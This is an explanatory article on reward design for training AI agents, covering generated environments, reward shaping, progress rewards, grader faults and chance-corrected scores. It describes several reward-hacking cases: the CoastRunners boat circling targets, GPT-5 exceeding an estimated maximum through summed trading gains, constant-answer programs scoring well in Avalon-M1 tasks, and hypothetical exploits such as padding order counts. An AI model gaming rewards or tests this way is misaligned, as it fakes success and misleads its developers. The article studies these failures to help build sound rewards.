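An agent that only follows the forecast gets 0, so it gets no reward for the part of the profit that takes no skill. The division also puts large and small businesses on one scale. Without it, a warehouse with profits in the hundreds of thousands would outweigh the shop during training. However, when the two reference values are close together, small differences in profit change the reward a lot. If the default made 990 in this shop, a difference of 5 in profit would change the reward by half a point.

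Solving the problem first also forces the author to decide early what the stock left on day 30 is worth, because a solver can't maximise profit without that value. If the author chooses the selling price, the solver will return the full-storeroom trick as the optimal plan, and the formula will give it full reward. But anyone who reads the plan before training starts will see an absurd order on day 30. Generators that never solve their own tasks don't provide this warning.

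### What the training achieved

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba language model with 35 billion parameters. Its mean score rose from 0.204 to 0.815 on five families, two of which it was trained on. A larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 0.429 without this training.

The untrained model started with a low score even though it could do the mathematics. It scored 0.962 when the researchers wrote out each problem in full and asked for an answer, but only 0.231 when it had the same numbers and had to act day by day through the tools. In one task, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods. The trained model planned all seven periods before making its first commitment and scored 1.

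Scores rose by an average of 0.56 on new instances of the practised problem families and 0.63 on three similar families that the agent had not practised. They rose by only 0.24 on two families with a different decision structure and 0.16 on three that limited how often the agent could probe.

These scores all come from the same pipeline, so they can't rule out reward hacking. A model that had learned to exploit a loophole shared by the training and test instances would score highly on both. Results on benchmarks with their own scoring rules are better evidence. The average on ten parts of BFCL V4, a test of calling software functions, rose from 61.25 to 64.08, and the score on 20 travel-planning tasks rose from 0.700 to 0.794.

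The largest gain was on E-Commerce Bench, where an agent runs online shops for 365 simulated days. After training, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844, compared with 165,224 for Qwen3.7-Max. The untrained model went bankrupt in one of its five runs, and the trained model never did. This benchmark is less independent than the other two, because Fan and Shen are also its first two authors and running a shop for a year resembles the stock-control tasks in the training set. But there is no obvious reason why a model that had learned only to exploit quirks in the generated code would improve there.

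To compare fixing the success rule first with writing the environment first, Shen and colleagues trained the same starting model on 2,200 EnvScaler tasks, with the same algorithm and number of updates. Its travel-planning score rose to 0.753, but its BFCL average fell to 58.56 and its shop balance hardly changed, at 52,661. VHD-Play did better on all three. But the two sets of tasks also differ in subject, length and type of reward, so the order of construction may not explain the difference. The researchers trained only once on each set, and they acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the outcome rule from that of the interface.

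### AutoGym starts with a recipe for the answer

Many office tasks involve finding the right records and drawing a conclusion from them, and no operations research solver applies. *AutoGym*, which a team at Amazon also released in September 2026, extends the idea of defining success first to such tasks. A language model first writes a blueprint that sets out the steps to the answer, the data those steps require, the criteria for success and some deliberate distractions. A check then confirms that the agent could discover every fact missing from the question. The system creates the database only after this check passes.

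In the team's main example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asian suppliers are "hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint specifies which deliveries count and where to find the target. The database has 800 deliveries, of which 96 count. The environment also contains traps, including a target of 85% for a different measure, suppliers that moved to another region and a tool that shows only 50 rows at a time. After building the database, AutoGym runs the blueprint's steps on it and finds that 78 of the 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, which is below the correct target of 90%.

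AutoGym fixes the method before the environment exists and calculates the answer afterwards, whereas VHD-Play fixes the answer in advance. They therefore handle the builder's mistakes differently. If AutoGym's database accidentally omits ten late deliveries, the calculated answer omits them too. The task remains consistent and solvable, which may be all that training needs. In VHD-Play, if an error changes the optimal plan's profit, the replay misses its target and the pipeline rejects the environment.

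Tasks generated from a blueprint can still be incorrect. In its harder configuration, AutoGym produced 350 candidates and kept 280 after three rounds of repair. Before repair, 57% of the candidates (about 200) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 39% of the retained tasks (about 109). The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143, so some of the hard tasks must have been hard only because they were broken. An easier configuration kept 297 of 350 candidates, and a set of tasks about dates and schedules kept 92 of 100. The reported cost is $2 to $5 per task with a mid-priced model, but this excludes the human checking of every retained task in the two 350-candidate sets.

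The blueprint also creates a weakness in the purchasing example. The manager asks only whether the suppliers are meeting the target, but the success criteria require the agent to report the delivery rate to within one percentage point. An agent that correctly replies "no, they are below the 90% target" answers the question but fails a criterion. AutoGym's prompts deliberately leave the form of the answer out of the question to make tasks harder. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a generator of command-line tasks, by contrast forbids tests with hidden requirements. It rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together, and admits a task only if the reference solution earns a reward of 1.

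AutoGym grades fixed outcomes with code and open-ended ones with language-model judges, which assess the agent's method as well as its answer. The judges' instructions suggest a reward of 0.3 to 0.5 for a wrong answer reached by good reasoning. There is also less evidence that AutoGym's tasks improve a model than there is for VHD-Play's. The team trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 600 instruction-following tasks and reports that the model's reward rose during training.

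### AutoEnv generates first and filters afterwards

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) follows the conventional order and relies on filters to remove the failures. A language model turns a short theme into a description of a game and then a formal specification. Coding agents turn the specification into a program, a level generator and a validator that estimates the highest possible reward on each level. The agents have up to 40 steps to repair their code, which then goes through three filters.

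The first check removes environments that crash or hang when an agent plays them briefly. The second requests up to 15 levels and tests basic properties, such as whether the agent can reach the goal. In the third, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 both play the environment. If the weaker model consistently earns more reward, the researchers treat the reward as close to random and discard the environment.

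Of 100 themes, 90 produced programs that ran, 87 of those produced valid levels, and 65 passed the comparison of models. People reviewed 25 of the themes before any code existed, and 80% of these succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. This suggests that settling the rules early helps even when the scoring comes later. Each environment cost $4.12 on average. The researchers chose 36 of the 65 as a benchmark, on which seven models scored between 12% and 49% of the estimated maximum.

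Comparing a weak model with a strong one takes little compute and doesn't require a known correct answer, and it should catch a reward that is random or that favors worse answers. It can't catch a loophole that takes skill to exploit, because the stronger model will probably exploit it better and the environment will pass. The comparison is also noisy. In the published results for one retained environment, PatternCompletion, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.34% and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 23.84%, although the filter is supposed to remove environments where the weaker model scores higher.

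In InterDimension, another retained environment, the generated reward does not match the stated task. The agent trades goods and currencies to maximise total profit. GPT-5 scored 138.84% of the supposed maximum, while the next best model scored 53.84%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the validator's estimate was cautious and that the reward adds up every gain without subtracting later losses. An agent that gains 100 and then loses it, ten times over, is credited with 1,000 despite making no overall profit. They consider this a conservative estimate and not a bug. But the stated goal was profit, and an owner would not accept such trading as profitable. By the definition used earlier, an agent that earns its score this way is hacking the reward.

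### When the model and the environment disagree

VHD-Play avoids the InterDimension problem in principle, since its maximum and its profits come from the same equations. But a language model writes much of the software that implements those equations. When Shen and colleagues used the smaller Qwen model as the setter, it delivered 22 of 30 requested environments, and one of the 22 failed to reproduce the solver's result. Qwen3.7-Max delivered all 30, although a sample of that size could easily miss a failure rate of a few per cent. The replay caught the bad environment, so the claim of agreement depends on the replay and not only on the shared equations.

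The researchers also audited ten environments from each of eight families. They ran three policies twice in each environment (the optimal policy, the default policy and one that did nothing), for 480 runs in total. No run crashed, repeated runs gave identical results, and no profit exceeded u*. The audit left out negotiation, one of the three families used for training, because the pipeline has no driver that can replay a negotiation solution. That family therefore did not get the most informative check.

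None of the three policies in the audit (the optimal plan, the default policy and the idle policy) tries to exploit flaws in the environment. If the shop's ordering tool accepted a negative quantity and paid the agent for returning goods it never had, the environment would still pass, but an agent in training might try this within a few thousand rollouts. Replay also can't detect an error in the English instructions, because the program that carries out the plan doesn't read them. If the setter wrongly wrote that storage was free, the replay would still match and the agent would learn that instructions are unreliable.

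Clipping the reward can hide a hack. An agent that used negative orders to make 5,000 in the shop would get a reward of 1, the same as an honest agent with a perfect month. GPT-5's score of 138.84% attracted attention only because AutoEnv did not clip it. A developer who uses the formula should therefore also keep the unclipped profit. When u* is an exact maximum, any higher profit proves that the environment does not match the model, which is stronger evidence than a score above AutoEnv's rough estimate. This check does not detect a cheat whose profit stays below u*.

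### Losses and unreachable maximums

At the lower end, clipping removes the difference between a poor result and a ruinous one. In one of Shen and colleagues' search tasks, the untrained model paid to inspect all 14 options and finished with a net loss of 40.71. It scored 0, the same score it would have received for a loss of 4,000. If every rollout of a task falls below the default, they all score 0 and provide no training signal.

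The formula can also favour gambling. An agent that makes a steady 680 a month in the shop gets an average reward of 0.6. One that places enormous bets, making 1,000 in seven months out of ten and losing 3,000 in the other three, gets 0.7, although it loses 200 a month on average. The trained model stayed solvent through five year-long runs on E-Commerce Bench, which suggests that it did not learn to gamble, but five runs are a small sample. A developer who cares about bankruptcies could set the reward's lower limit at −1 or −2 instead of 0, but a few terrible rollouts would then have more influence on training.

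A perfect score may also be impossible. In the Shenzhen warehouse, the agent can probe all three products before it orders anything, so it can know everything the solver knew. In the 30-day shop, the agent has no probe and must order without knowing tomorrow's demand. If the best policy there averages 760, its reward is 0.7, and the agent that scored 0.6 was only 0.1 below the practical limit. Shen and colleagues state that no agent can reliably reach the maximum in two of their families, because doing so would require knowing in advance how the options turn out.

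An unreachable maximum does limited damage within one task, because training compares rollouts that share the same maximum. The rollouts keep their order, but the differences between their scores shrink, so the task influences the model less than one with a realistic maximum would. Comparisons across task families are distorted more. The trained model scored 0.912 on stock control and 0.607 on one kind of scheduling, where the agent could probe only some of the items, and part of that gap may come from how reachable each maximum was.

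### Which tasks the method covers

VHD-Play requires a task with known rules, a numerical outcome and a problem small enough to solve. The eleven families that Shen and colleagues tested include routing, budgeting, scheduling, choosing sites for facilities, bargaining and deciding when to stop a search. The difficulty of tasks within a family is easy to increase. When the researchers enlarged one budgeting problem from 6 items over 5 periods to 11 items over 11 periods, the untrained model's score fell from 0.432 to 0.085. Models trained separately at each size scored 0.843 and 0.946.

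Exact solutions become impractical as the number of products grows. A solver can quickly work through three products with storage for five units each, which have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of stock levels. Ten such products have about 60 million, and a real shop with hundreds of products is far beyond this method. The designer then has to simplify the shop or accept an approximate maximum profit, which makes the alarm for impossible profits less reliable.

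Some tasks don't need an optimum. *RLVE* (2025) pairs a program that generates problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, with another that checks the answers. This suits questions with a definite answer, where checking is often easier than solving. AutoGym's blueprints can handle searches through business records. There are no equations from which to derive both the environment and the score for repairing software, writing a report or calming an angry customer, so a developer still has to write tests or use a judge.

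Even in stock control, the solver takes the objective as given. The Shenzhen model assigns a cost of 0.46 to each servo motor that a customer wanted and couldn't buy, and the optimal plan depends on that figure. If the firm really loses 20 because the disappointed customer never comes back, the solver's plan will be optimal for the wrong costs.

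## Why rewards for partial progress are often avoided

In the 30-day shop, the agent receives its profit score only once, after the last evening. An untrained agent may score 0 month after month and learn nothing. One remedy is to also reward the agent during the month, for instance each time it places an order. Researchers call this practice reward shaping. The rewards given along the way are intermediate rewards, and the one for the final result is the terminal reward.

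Many developers avoid rewarding partial progress because an intermediate reward is given for a sign of progress, and an agent can often produce the sign without the progress. For example, good shopkeepers place orders, but an agent rewarded for placing orders can do so without running the shop well. If the sign is easier to produce than the progress, training will tend to reinforce producing the sign alone. A terminal reward can also be wrong, but the agent receives it only once per rollout. An agent can often collect an intermediate reward many times in one rollout, so a small mistake in the rule can give it more reward than completing the task would.

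### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

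DeepMind (2020) later used the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changes the best policy. The points worked like an added bonus, although they were the game's own score. A boat that hits each target once has to travel along the course, so hits are a reasonable sign of progress as long as the targets don't reappear.

OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human players, or that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. These fixes are practical for one game but much less so for a generator's thousands of environments, where nobody watches most of the rollouts.

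### A bonus for placing orders

Suppose the shop's designer adds 0.05 to the reward for every order. The best possible plan has a profit score of 1 and places six orders, so an agent that follows it earns 1.0 + 6 × 0.05 = 1.3. An agent that needlessly orders every day, and loses all the profit that skill could have added, earns 0 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.5.

Pointless ordering therefore earns more reward than perfect trading, and combining the two earns even more. With the earlier profits of 200 for the default and 1,000 for the best plan, a bonus of 0.05 is worth as much as 40 of profit. If a delivery costs 20, the agent gains by splitting its six sensible orders into 30 small ones. The 24 extra deliveries cost 480 and reduce the profit from 1,000 to 520, ignoring any savings on storage.

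| Behaviour | Profit score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, six orders | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Pointless order every day | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensible quantities in 30 deliveries | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The agent in the last row would also be the hardest to catch, because it keeps the shelves stocked and makes a profit. Someone skimming its records might notice only that it is slightly fussy.

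A smaller bonus would fix this shop. An extra delivery lowers the profit score by 20 / 800 = 0.025, so with a bonus of 0.02 per order, splitting orders would no longer raise the total reward. In general, a bonus has to be smaller than the least score an agent can lose by faking the sign of progress it rewards. A designer can calculate that loss for one shop with one delivery fee, but a generator would have to calculate it for every environment it writes, including for any fakes made possible by bugs in its own code.

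### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference, and the agent's reward is the change in potential, which is negative when the potential falls.

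For the shop, let γ = 1 and let Φ be 0.05 when there is stock on the shelves and 0 when there isn't. Φ is also 0 at the start and after the close of day 30, whatever the shelves hold. A month might go like this:

| Event | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery, day 1 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Ten more orders while stocked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shelves run out, day 12 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
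| New delivery, day 13 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Month closes | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The bonuses add up to 0, and they do so for any other month too. Over T steps the sum is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = 0

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Since every month receives the same total bonus, the most profitable policy remains the best one, and ordering every day earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any bonus that lacks this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy, though it may be harmless in others.

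The deduction at the end matters because a language-model agent's state includes everything that has happened so far, so a designer could define Φ as 0.05 times the number of orders placed. Each order then adds 0.05 to the reward, just as the harmful bonus does, and the only difference is that an agent with 30 orders loses 1.50 when the month closes. If the rollout hits its length limit and the environment stops without making the deduction, the agent keeps the 1.50, and training rewards it for running out of time.

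Dropping the negative rewards also breaks the cancellation. To avoid punishing an agent for empty shelves, a designer might reward restocking without penalizing running out. The agent could then gain reward by repeatedly emptying and refilling the shelves, much like the boat with its targets. The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one used in training. If training discounts rewards by 1% a day but the bonus assumes no discount, a reward of 0.05 on day 1 outweighs a penalty of 0.05 on day 30, which counts for only about 0.037.

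Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the best policy, which a training run of ordinary length may never approach, so it does not predict what a model will learn in such a run. How the bonuses affect learning during the run depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit.

When training compares only the total rewards of rollouts, as it often does for language models, a cancelling bonus has no effect because it sums to zero within each total, so eight failed months still score 0 each. If the algorithm instead credits each action with all the payments that follow it, the bonus changes only the noise in the updates, since later charges offset earlier gains on average. The bonus can speed up learning if the algorithm gives more weight to payments that come soon after an action, but a badly chosen potential can then slow learning down. If Φ were highest when the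 storeroom was full, such an algorithm might spend its first updates learning to buy too much, and a run with only a few dozen updates could end before it had unlearned this.

### What a terminal reward wastes

The case for intermediate rewards rests mainly on arithmetic. If a policy solves a task with probability p, and training compares G independent rollouts of it, the chance that they all fail is

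(1 − p)^G

With a pass-or-fail reward, a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. In *Tev*, a project on training agents for long computer tasks, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate that 66% of groups of eight fail entirely when each rollout has a 5% chance of success, and 92% when the chance is 1%. They trained with groups of 24, which lowers those figures to about 29% and 79% but takes three times as many rollouts.

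Developers can throw away the failed groups and sample others. This wastes little on short tasks, but on long ones, failures are most common at the start of training, when the model most needs guidance. Even in a group with one success, a rollout that missed by one step receives the same negative credit as one that did nothing.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the loss with eight attempts to build a clean database from six months of messy retail records. Two attempts submitted incomplete databases, five reached their text limit, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. With a pass-or-fail reward for submitted work, all eight score 0.

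Long rollouts cause a further difficulty, even when some of them succeed. In the organisations of agents behind Avalon-M1, a rollout could contain millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and every token the model wrote received the same credit. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives credit to many tokens that may not have affected the result, which makes the training signal noisy.

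### Learned judges of each step

A process reward is a reward for the individual steps of a solution, such as the lines of a proof or the actions of an agent. Assigning it requires a way to tell good steps from bad ones. One option is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding partial progress while developing its reasoning model R1, and its 2025 paper lists this among the attempts that failed. DeepSeek gave three reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a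 search, but considered the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Only the last of these reasons concerns hacking. The others concern whether a usable signal can be obtained at all, and they matter less in environments with clear intermediate states. Nobody knows exactly how to divide reasoning into steps, but a program can check whether a database table has the right rows.

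### Estimating the value of a step by sampling

A developer can avoid a learned scorer by letting the model finish the task several times from a given point and counting how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in one of four attempts started before a step and three of four started after it, the step seems to have helped. This bases the process reward on final answers, but the estimate is noisy and the extra attempts take a lot of compute.

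In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding partial progress with rewarding final answers alone on mathematics problems, using GRPO, the common method of training on comparisons within a group. To reward partial progress, they cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. After the same number of updates, a small model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on final answers alone, but the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. When both methods generated the same amount of text, the model rewarded for partial progress received only 50 updates, against 584 for the other, and ended 14.3 points less accurate. With equal training time, it ended 7.8 points less accurate.

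Using one continuation instead of four reduced these deficits to 6.8 and 2.2 points. In a separate experiment with a different training recipe, giving the process reward a very high weight lowered performance by 12.4 points, even without counting the extra computing. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training, although the part of the update that distinguished between steps still pointed almost exactly in the direction given by a reference calculation. Singh and colleagues think the model over-optimised the reward, so even a reward that correctly identifies helpful steps can do harm if training optimises it too strongly.

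These experiments used small models and short solutions, most limited to a few hundred tokens. Rewards for partial progress might be more useful for an agent whose rollouts last hours, because terminal rewards are rarer there. But finishing an hours-long task four more times from each of five points would also take far more compute than doing the same for a mathematics problem.

### Calculating progress from a known answer

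The *Tev* environments avoid both learned scorers and extra attempts. Like VHD-Play, their generator starts from the correct answer. For the retail task, a program creates complete, correct records of customers, products and sales. It writes them to ordinary files, then damages the files and logs each change, for example by duplicating or removing entries. Because it keeps the undamaged records, it can determine what the database should look like after every stage of the repair.

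The progress score Φ is a weighted average over the stages. Each stage gets a mark between 0 and 1, but a stage's mark can't exceed that of any earlier stage it depends on, so a polished final report earns nothing if the data underneath are wrong. Φ falls again if the agent destroys finished work. Over a whole rollout the reward comes to

reward = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

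The agent receives the second part turn by turn, as Φ rises or falls. Unlike the bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell, it is not subtracted at the end. Hu and colleagues keep it deliberately, so that failed rollouts with different amounts of progress get different rewards, but this changes the objective.

With this change, training can favour a method that never passes over one that sometimes does, even though a pass earns 1.25 and a failure never more than 0.25. A bold method that passes 15% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing useful averages 0.15 × 1.25 = 0.19. A cautious method that always stops at Φ = 0.9 and never passes averages more, at 0.225. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference can reverse in this way when a policy's results vary.

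They also tested the progress score before using it. Each environment had to give a score of zero to each of 14 attempts at cheating, and Φ had to rise steadily along a correct solution. The progress score and the final pass-or-fail test had to use separate code, so that a fault in one would not automatically appear in the other.

The published results favour the progress reward, but by a small margin. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same environments with and without it, then tested the model on computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The average graded score was 0.25 both before training and after training with only the terminal reward, and 0.29 after training with the progress reward. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 6% in the first two cases and 11% in the third. These percentages fit a test of 18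 tasks, so the model trained with the progress reward probably solved two tasks instead of one.

The progress reward had a clearer effect on computing time, cutting each training step from 16.7 hours of processor time to 9.0, perhaps because fewer groups had to be discarded. A larger model trained with the progress reward also improved on several benchmarks, but the published results do not separate the effect of the reward from that of the new tasks.

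One variant rewarded the agent after every turn for the current level of Φ instead of the change in Φ. Its average score was the same 0.29, but its rollouts grew longer, and more of them reached the length limit before the agent submitted anything. The agent could collect the reward repeatedly just by staying in a good state. This is a mild version of the boat's behaviour, even though Φ measured progress exactly.

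### Gates on a finished result

Partial credit can also come entirely at the end. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write small interactive web applications. Their environment examines each finished application in a fixed order, and the application has to pass each gate before it can earn more:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format or errors in the source code | 0 |
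| Valid code that fails when it runs | 0.1 |
| Application that runs | 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − penalties for unmet requirements) |

The penalties are capped, so every application that runs scores at least slightly above 0.2. The gates prevent an application that doesn't work at all from earning marks for attractive features. A language model judges whether the requirements are met, and it has the usual weaknesses of such judges.

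All the versions in the comparison started from a model that solved 26.85% of the tasks in MiniAppBench, a benchmark for such applications. Training with a reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise raised this score to only 27.00%. The gated reward raised it to 33.00%, and also using the judge's diagnosis of each fault raised it to 41.25%. When an application scored below its group's average, the lines of code that the judge blamed received a larger penalty. When it scored above average, the other lines received slightly more credit.

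That second improvement is larger than the one from the gates, and it needed no extra rewards, only a change in how the application's existing reward was distributed over the text. An alternative that always penalised the blamed lines, even in above-average applications, reached 37.00%.

Each figure is an average of eight evaluations, which shows little about how much the result would vary across training runs. MiniAppBench and the study also share some authors. On a separate benchmark, ArtifactsBench, the full method improved the score from 71.71 to 76.19, but the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

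The gates give a small reward to trivial policies. A blank page that runs without errors earns a little over 0.2 even though it meets none of the requirements. If every other attempt in its group crashes, training will favour the blank page. Favouring it may be a useful first step towards pages that work, but only if better pages soon appear in the same groups.

### Graded final scores and curricula

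The shop's profit score is also a graded terminal reward. It distinguishes a month worth 680 from one worth 700 without rewarding any particular way of getting there. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to improve methods for training AI systems, also uses graded scores, because a pass or fail against a baseline would hide the difference between failing narrowly and failing completely.

However, a graded score needs a sensible scale. One task in that benchmark uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, where 1 is perfect. An agent that lowers perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 has covered 71% of the distance to perfect on a linear scale, but only 30% on a logarithmic scale, which better fits the way prediction errors build up. In training, the scale would determine which improvements earn the most reward, so a poor choice could distort learning even if the agent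 had no loophole to exploit.

Another way to get more from a terminal reward is to choose tasks that the model sometimes solves. Singh and colleagues predicted the model's chance of success on 24 candidate problems at a time and trained mostly on those closest to 50%. With the same amount of generated text, this improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another. The gain is modest, and the ordinary method came within half a point of the new one when its initial learning rate was doubled.

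A curriculum can also start with short tasks and lengthen them. The shop's agent might first run the business for five days, then ten, then thirty, with the same profit rule throughout. Zarov and colleagues raised the time limit in their training run from two hours to just over five. They focused on tasks where an unfinished attempt still has a meaningful score, such as the value of a portfolio or the share of tests a program passes. They did not measure how much the shorter early attempts helped.

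When the shop's month is shorter, for example ending on day 5, the agent has less time to sell what it bought, so a rule that values leftover stock badly will affect more of its score. Each month length also needs its own default and best profits, which the solver can supply.

### Reward-design faults in Avalon-M1

Some of the 11 Avalon-M1 environments with reward-design faults gave more reward for more tool calls, which is a variant of the order bonus. Others rewarded passive or losing play as much as winning. Zarov and colleagues list two remedies, which are rewarding only the final result and measuring what a passive player gets to use as the baseline for the score. They don't report how much reward agents gained from these faults.

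In another group of their environments, agents build software from scratch, such as a database engine or a C compiler, and earn what the researchers call a "telescoping reward". The researchers do not define the term in their section on rewards, where they say only that a rollout's reward is the undiscounted sum of everything the agents earn. If the word has its usual meaning, each submission earns the rise in the program's score since the previous one, and the total is the final score minus the starting score.

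That total would be a graded final score given out in stages. It would be closer to the progress reward in *Tev* than to the bonus in the theorem, which cancels to zero. Resubmitting the same program would earn nothing extra. But the environment would also have to subtract reward whenever the score fell, or reward only improvements on the best result so far. Otherwise the agents could earn more by breaking their program and repairing it.

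The team still used some shaping. It subtracted reward for malformed tool calls and calls that caused errors. An agent can reduce these penalties by making fewer calls, even useful ones. In several environments where rewards could be negative, the team also excluded rollouts that earned exactly zero, to discourage agents from doing nothing.

Another penalty applied when the chief executive hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. The team wanted the model to practise working as an organisation, so hiring was itself a goal. But on some tasks, hiring is a poor sign of good work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the trained model solved 48.3% alone and 41.6% when it could hire eight specialists.

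## Grading the final result

A terminal reward is reliable only if the final check is accurate and actually runs. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, the grader compares the company's database after the conversation with the one a correct agent would leave. The grader runs only if the conversation ends in a way the software recognises. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that often finished with an ordinary closing message. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the expected stop signal, so the software recorded a reward of zero without checking the database. When the researchers replayed the agent's actions and ran the grader, the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43.

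### Trivial policies that score well

A trivial policy gives a constant answer, guesses at random or does nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counts 5 of the 115 retail tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

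Subtracting 38 points from every agent's average would make the published ranking easier to interpret, but it wouldn't help in training, because training compares rollouts of the same task. On the ticket task, an idle agent gets full reward, while an agent that looks up the booking and accidentally changes it gets nothing. The task itself has to change, for example by requiring the agent to tell the customer why the ticket can't be changed or to deal with a second request that it can fulfil.

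Zarov and colleagues describe several Avalon-M1 environments in which a program could earn much of the score by giving the same answer to every input. One task was to write a graphics driver, which has to compile small programs called shaders and report an error if a shader is faulty. The shader was faulty in 93% of the visible test cases. The three highest scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and a driver that rejected every shader earned about 80% as much as each of them. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another task, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest program, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score.

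A chemistry task had a less obvious version of the fault. The agent had to propose ingredients for making a given molecule, and the grader measured how closely they resembled the true ingredients. Molecules resemble their ingredients, so an agent that submitted the given molecule as its own ingredient scored 0.67, while wrong answers from honest attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

### Correcting a score for chance

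Meteorologists met this problem in 1884. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had predicted where tornadoes would and would not occur, and 2,708 of his 2,803 predictions, over 96%, were right. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) recounts how critics quickly pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

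The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a better score the same year. Doctors know the formula as Youden's J, after the statistician who proposed it for medical tests in 1950:

J = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

The true-positive rate is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, and the true-negative rate is the share of quiet cases that the forecaster predicted would be quiet. Finley correctly predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes and 2,680 of 2,752 quiet cases, so his J was 0.549 + 0.974 − 1 = 0.52. The person who always says "no tornado" gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

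One Avalon-M1 environment tried to solve the problem by multiplying. Its task was to write cryptographic software that accepts valid test items and rejects invalid ones, and for each group of items the grader multiplied the pass rate on the valid items by the pass rate on the invalid ones. A constant answer then earns 1 × 0 = 0, as intended. But a program that flips a coin for each item gets about half of each kind right, and earns

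0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or a quarter of the points. Zarov and colleagues calculated that such a program would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. With Youden's J the coin-flipper's expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a biased coin does no better.

| Program | Valid items right | Invalid items right | Product | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
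| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin that says "valid" 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Genuine but imperfect | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

The zeros for the coins are averages. In any one group a guesser may do better or worse than chance, and J is negative when it does worse. If a designer clips negative rewards to zero, guessing again earns a positive reward on average, because losses in unlucky groups no longer offset gains in lucky ones. In a group with one valid and one invalid item, the guesser gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), one right half of the time (J = 0) and both wrong a quarter of the time (J = −1). Its average reward is 0 without clipping and 0.25 with it, the same as the product gave. This bonus shrinks as the groups grow, to about 0.14 with four items of each kind and 0.04 with fifty. Averaging the unclipped values over all the groups and clipping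 only the final total removes most of it.

J also has a drawback when one kind of item is rare. If 7 of 100 shaders are good, each good shader is worth 1/7 of a point and each faulty one 1/93, so one wrong reference answer among the seven distorts the score badly. Adding good shaders would help more than changing the formula.

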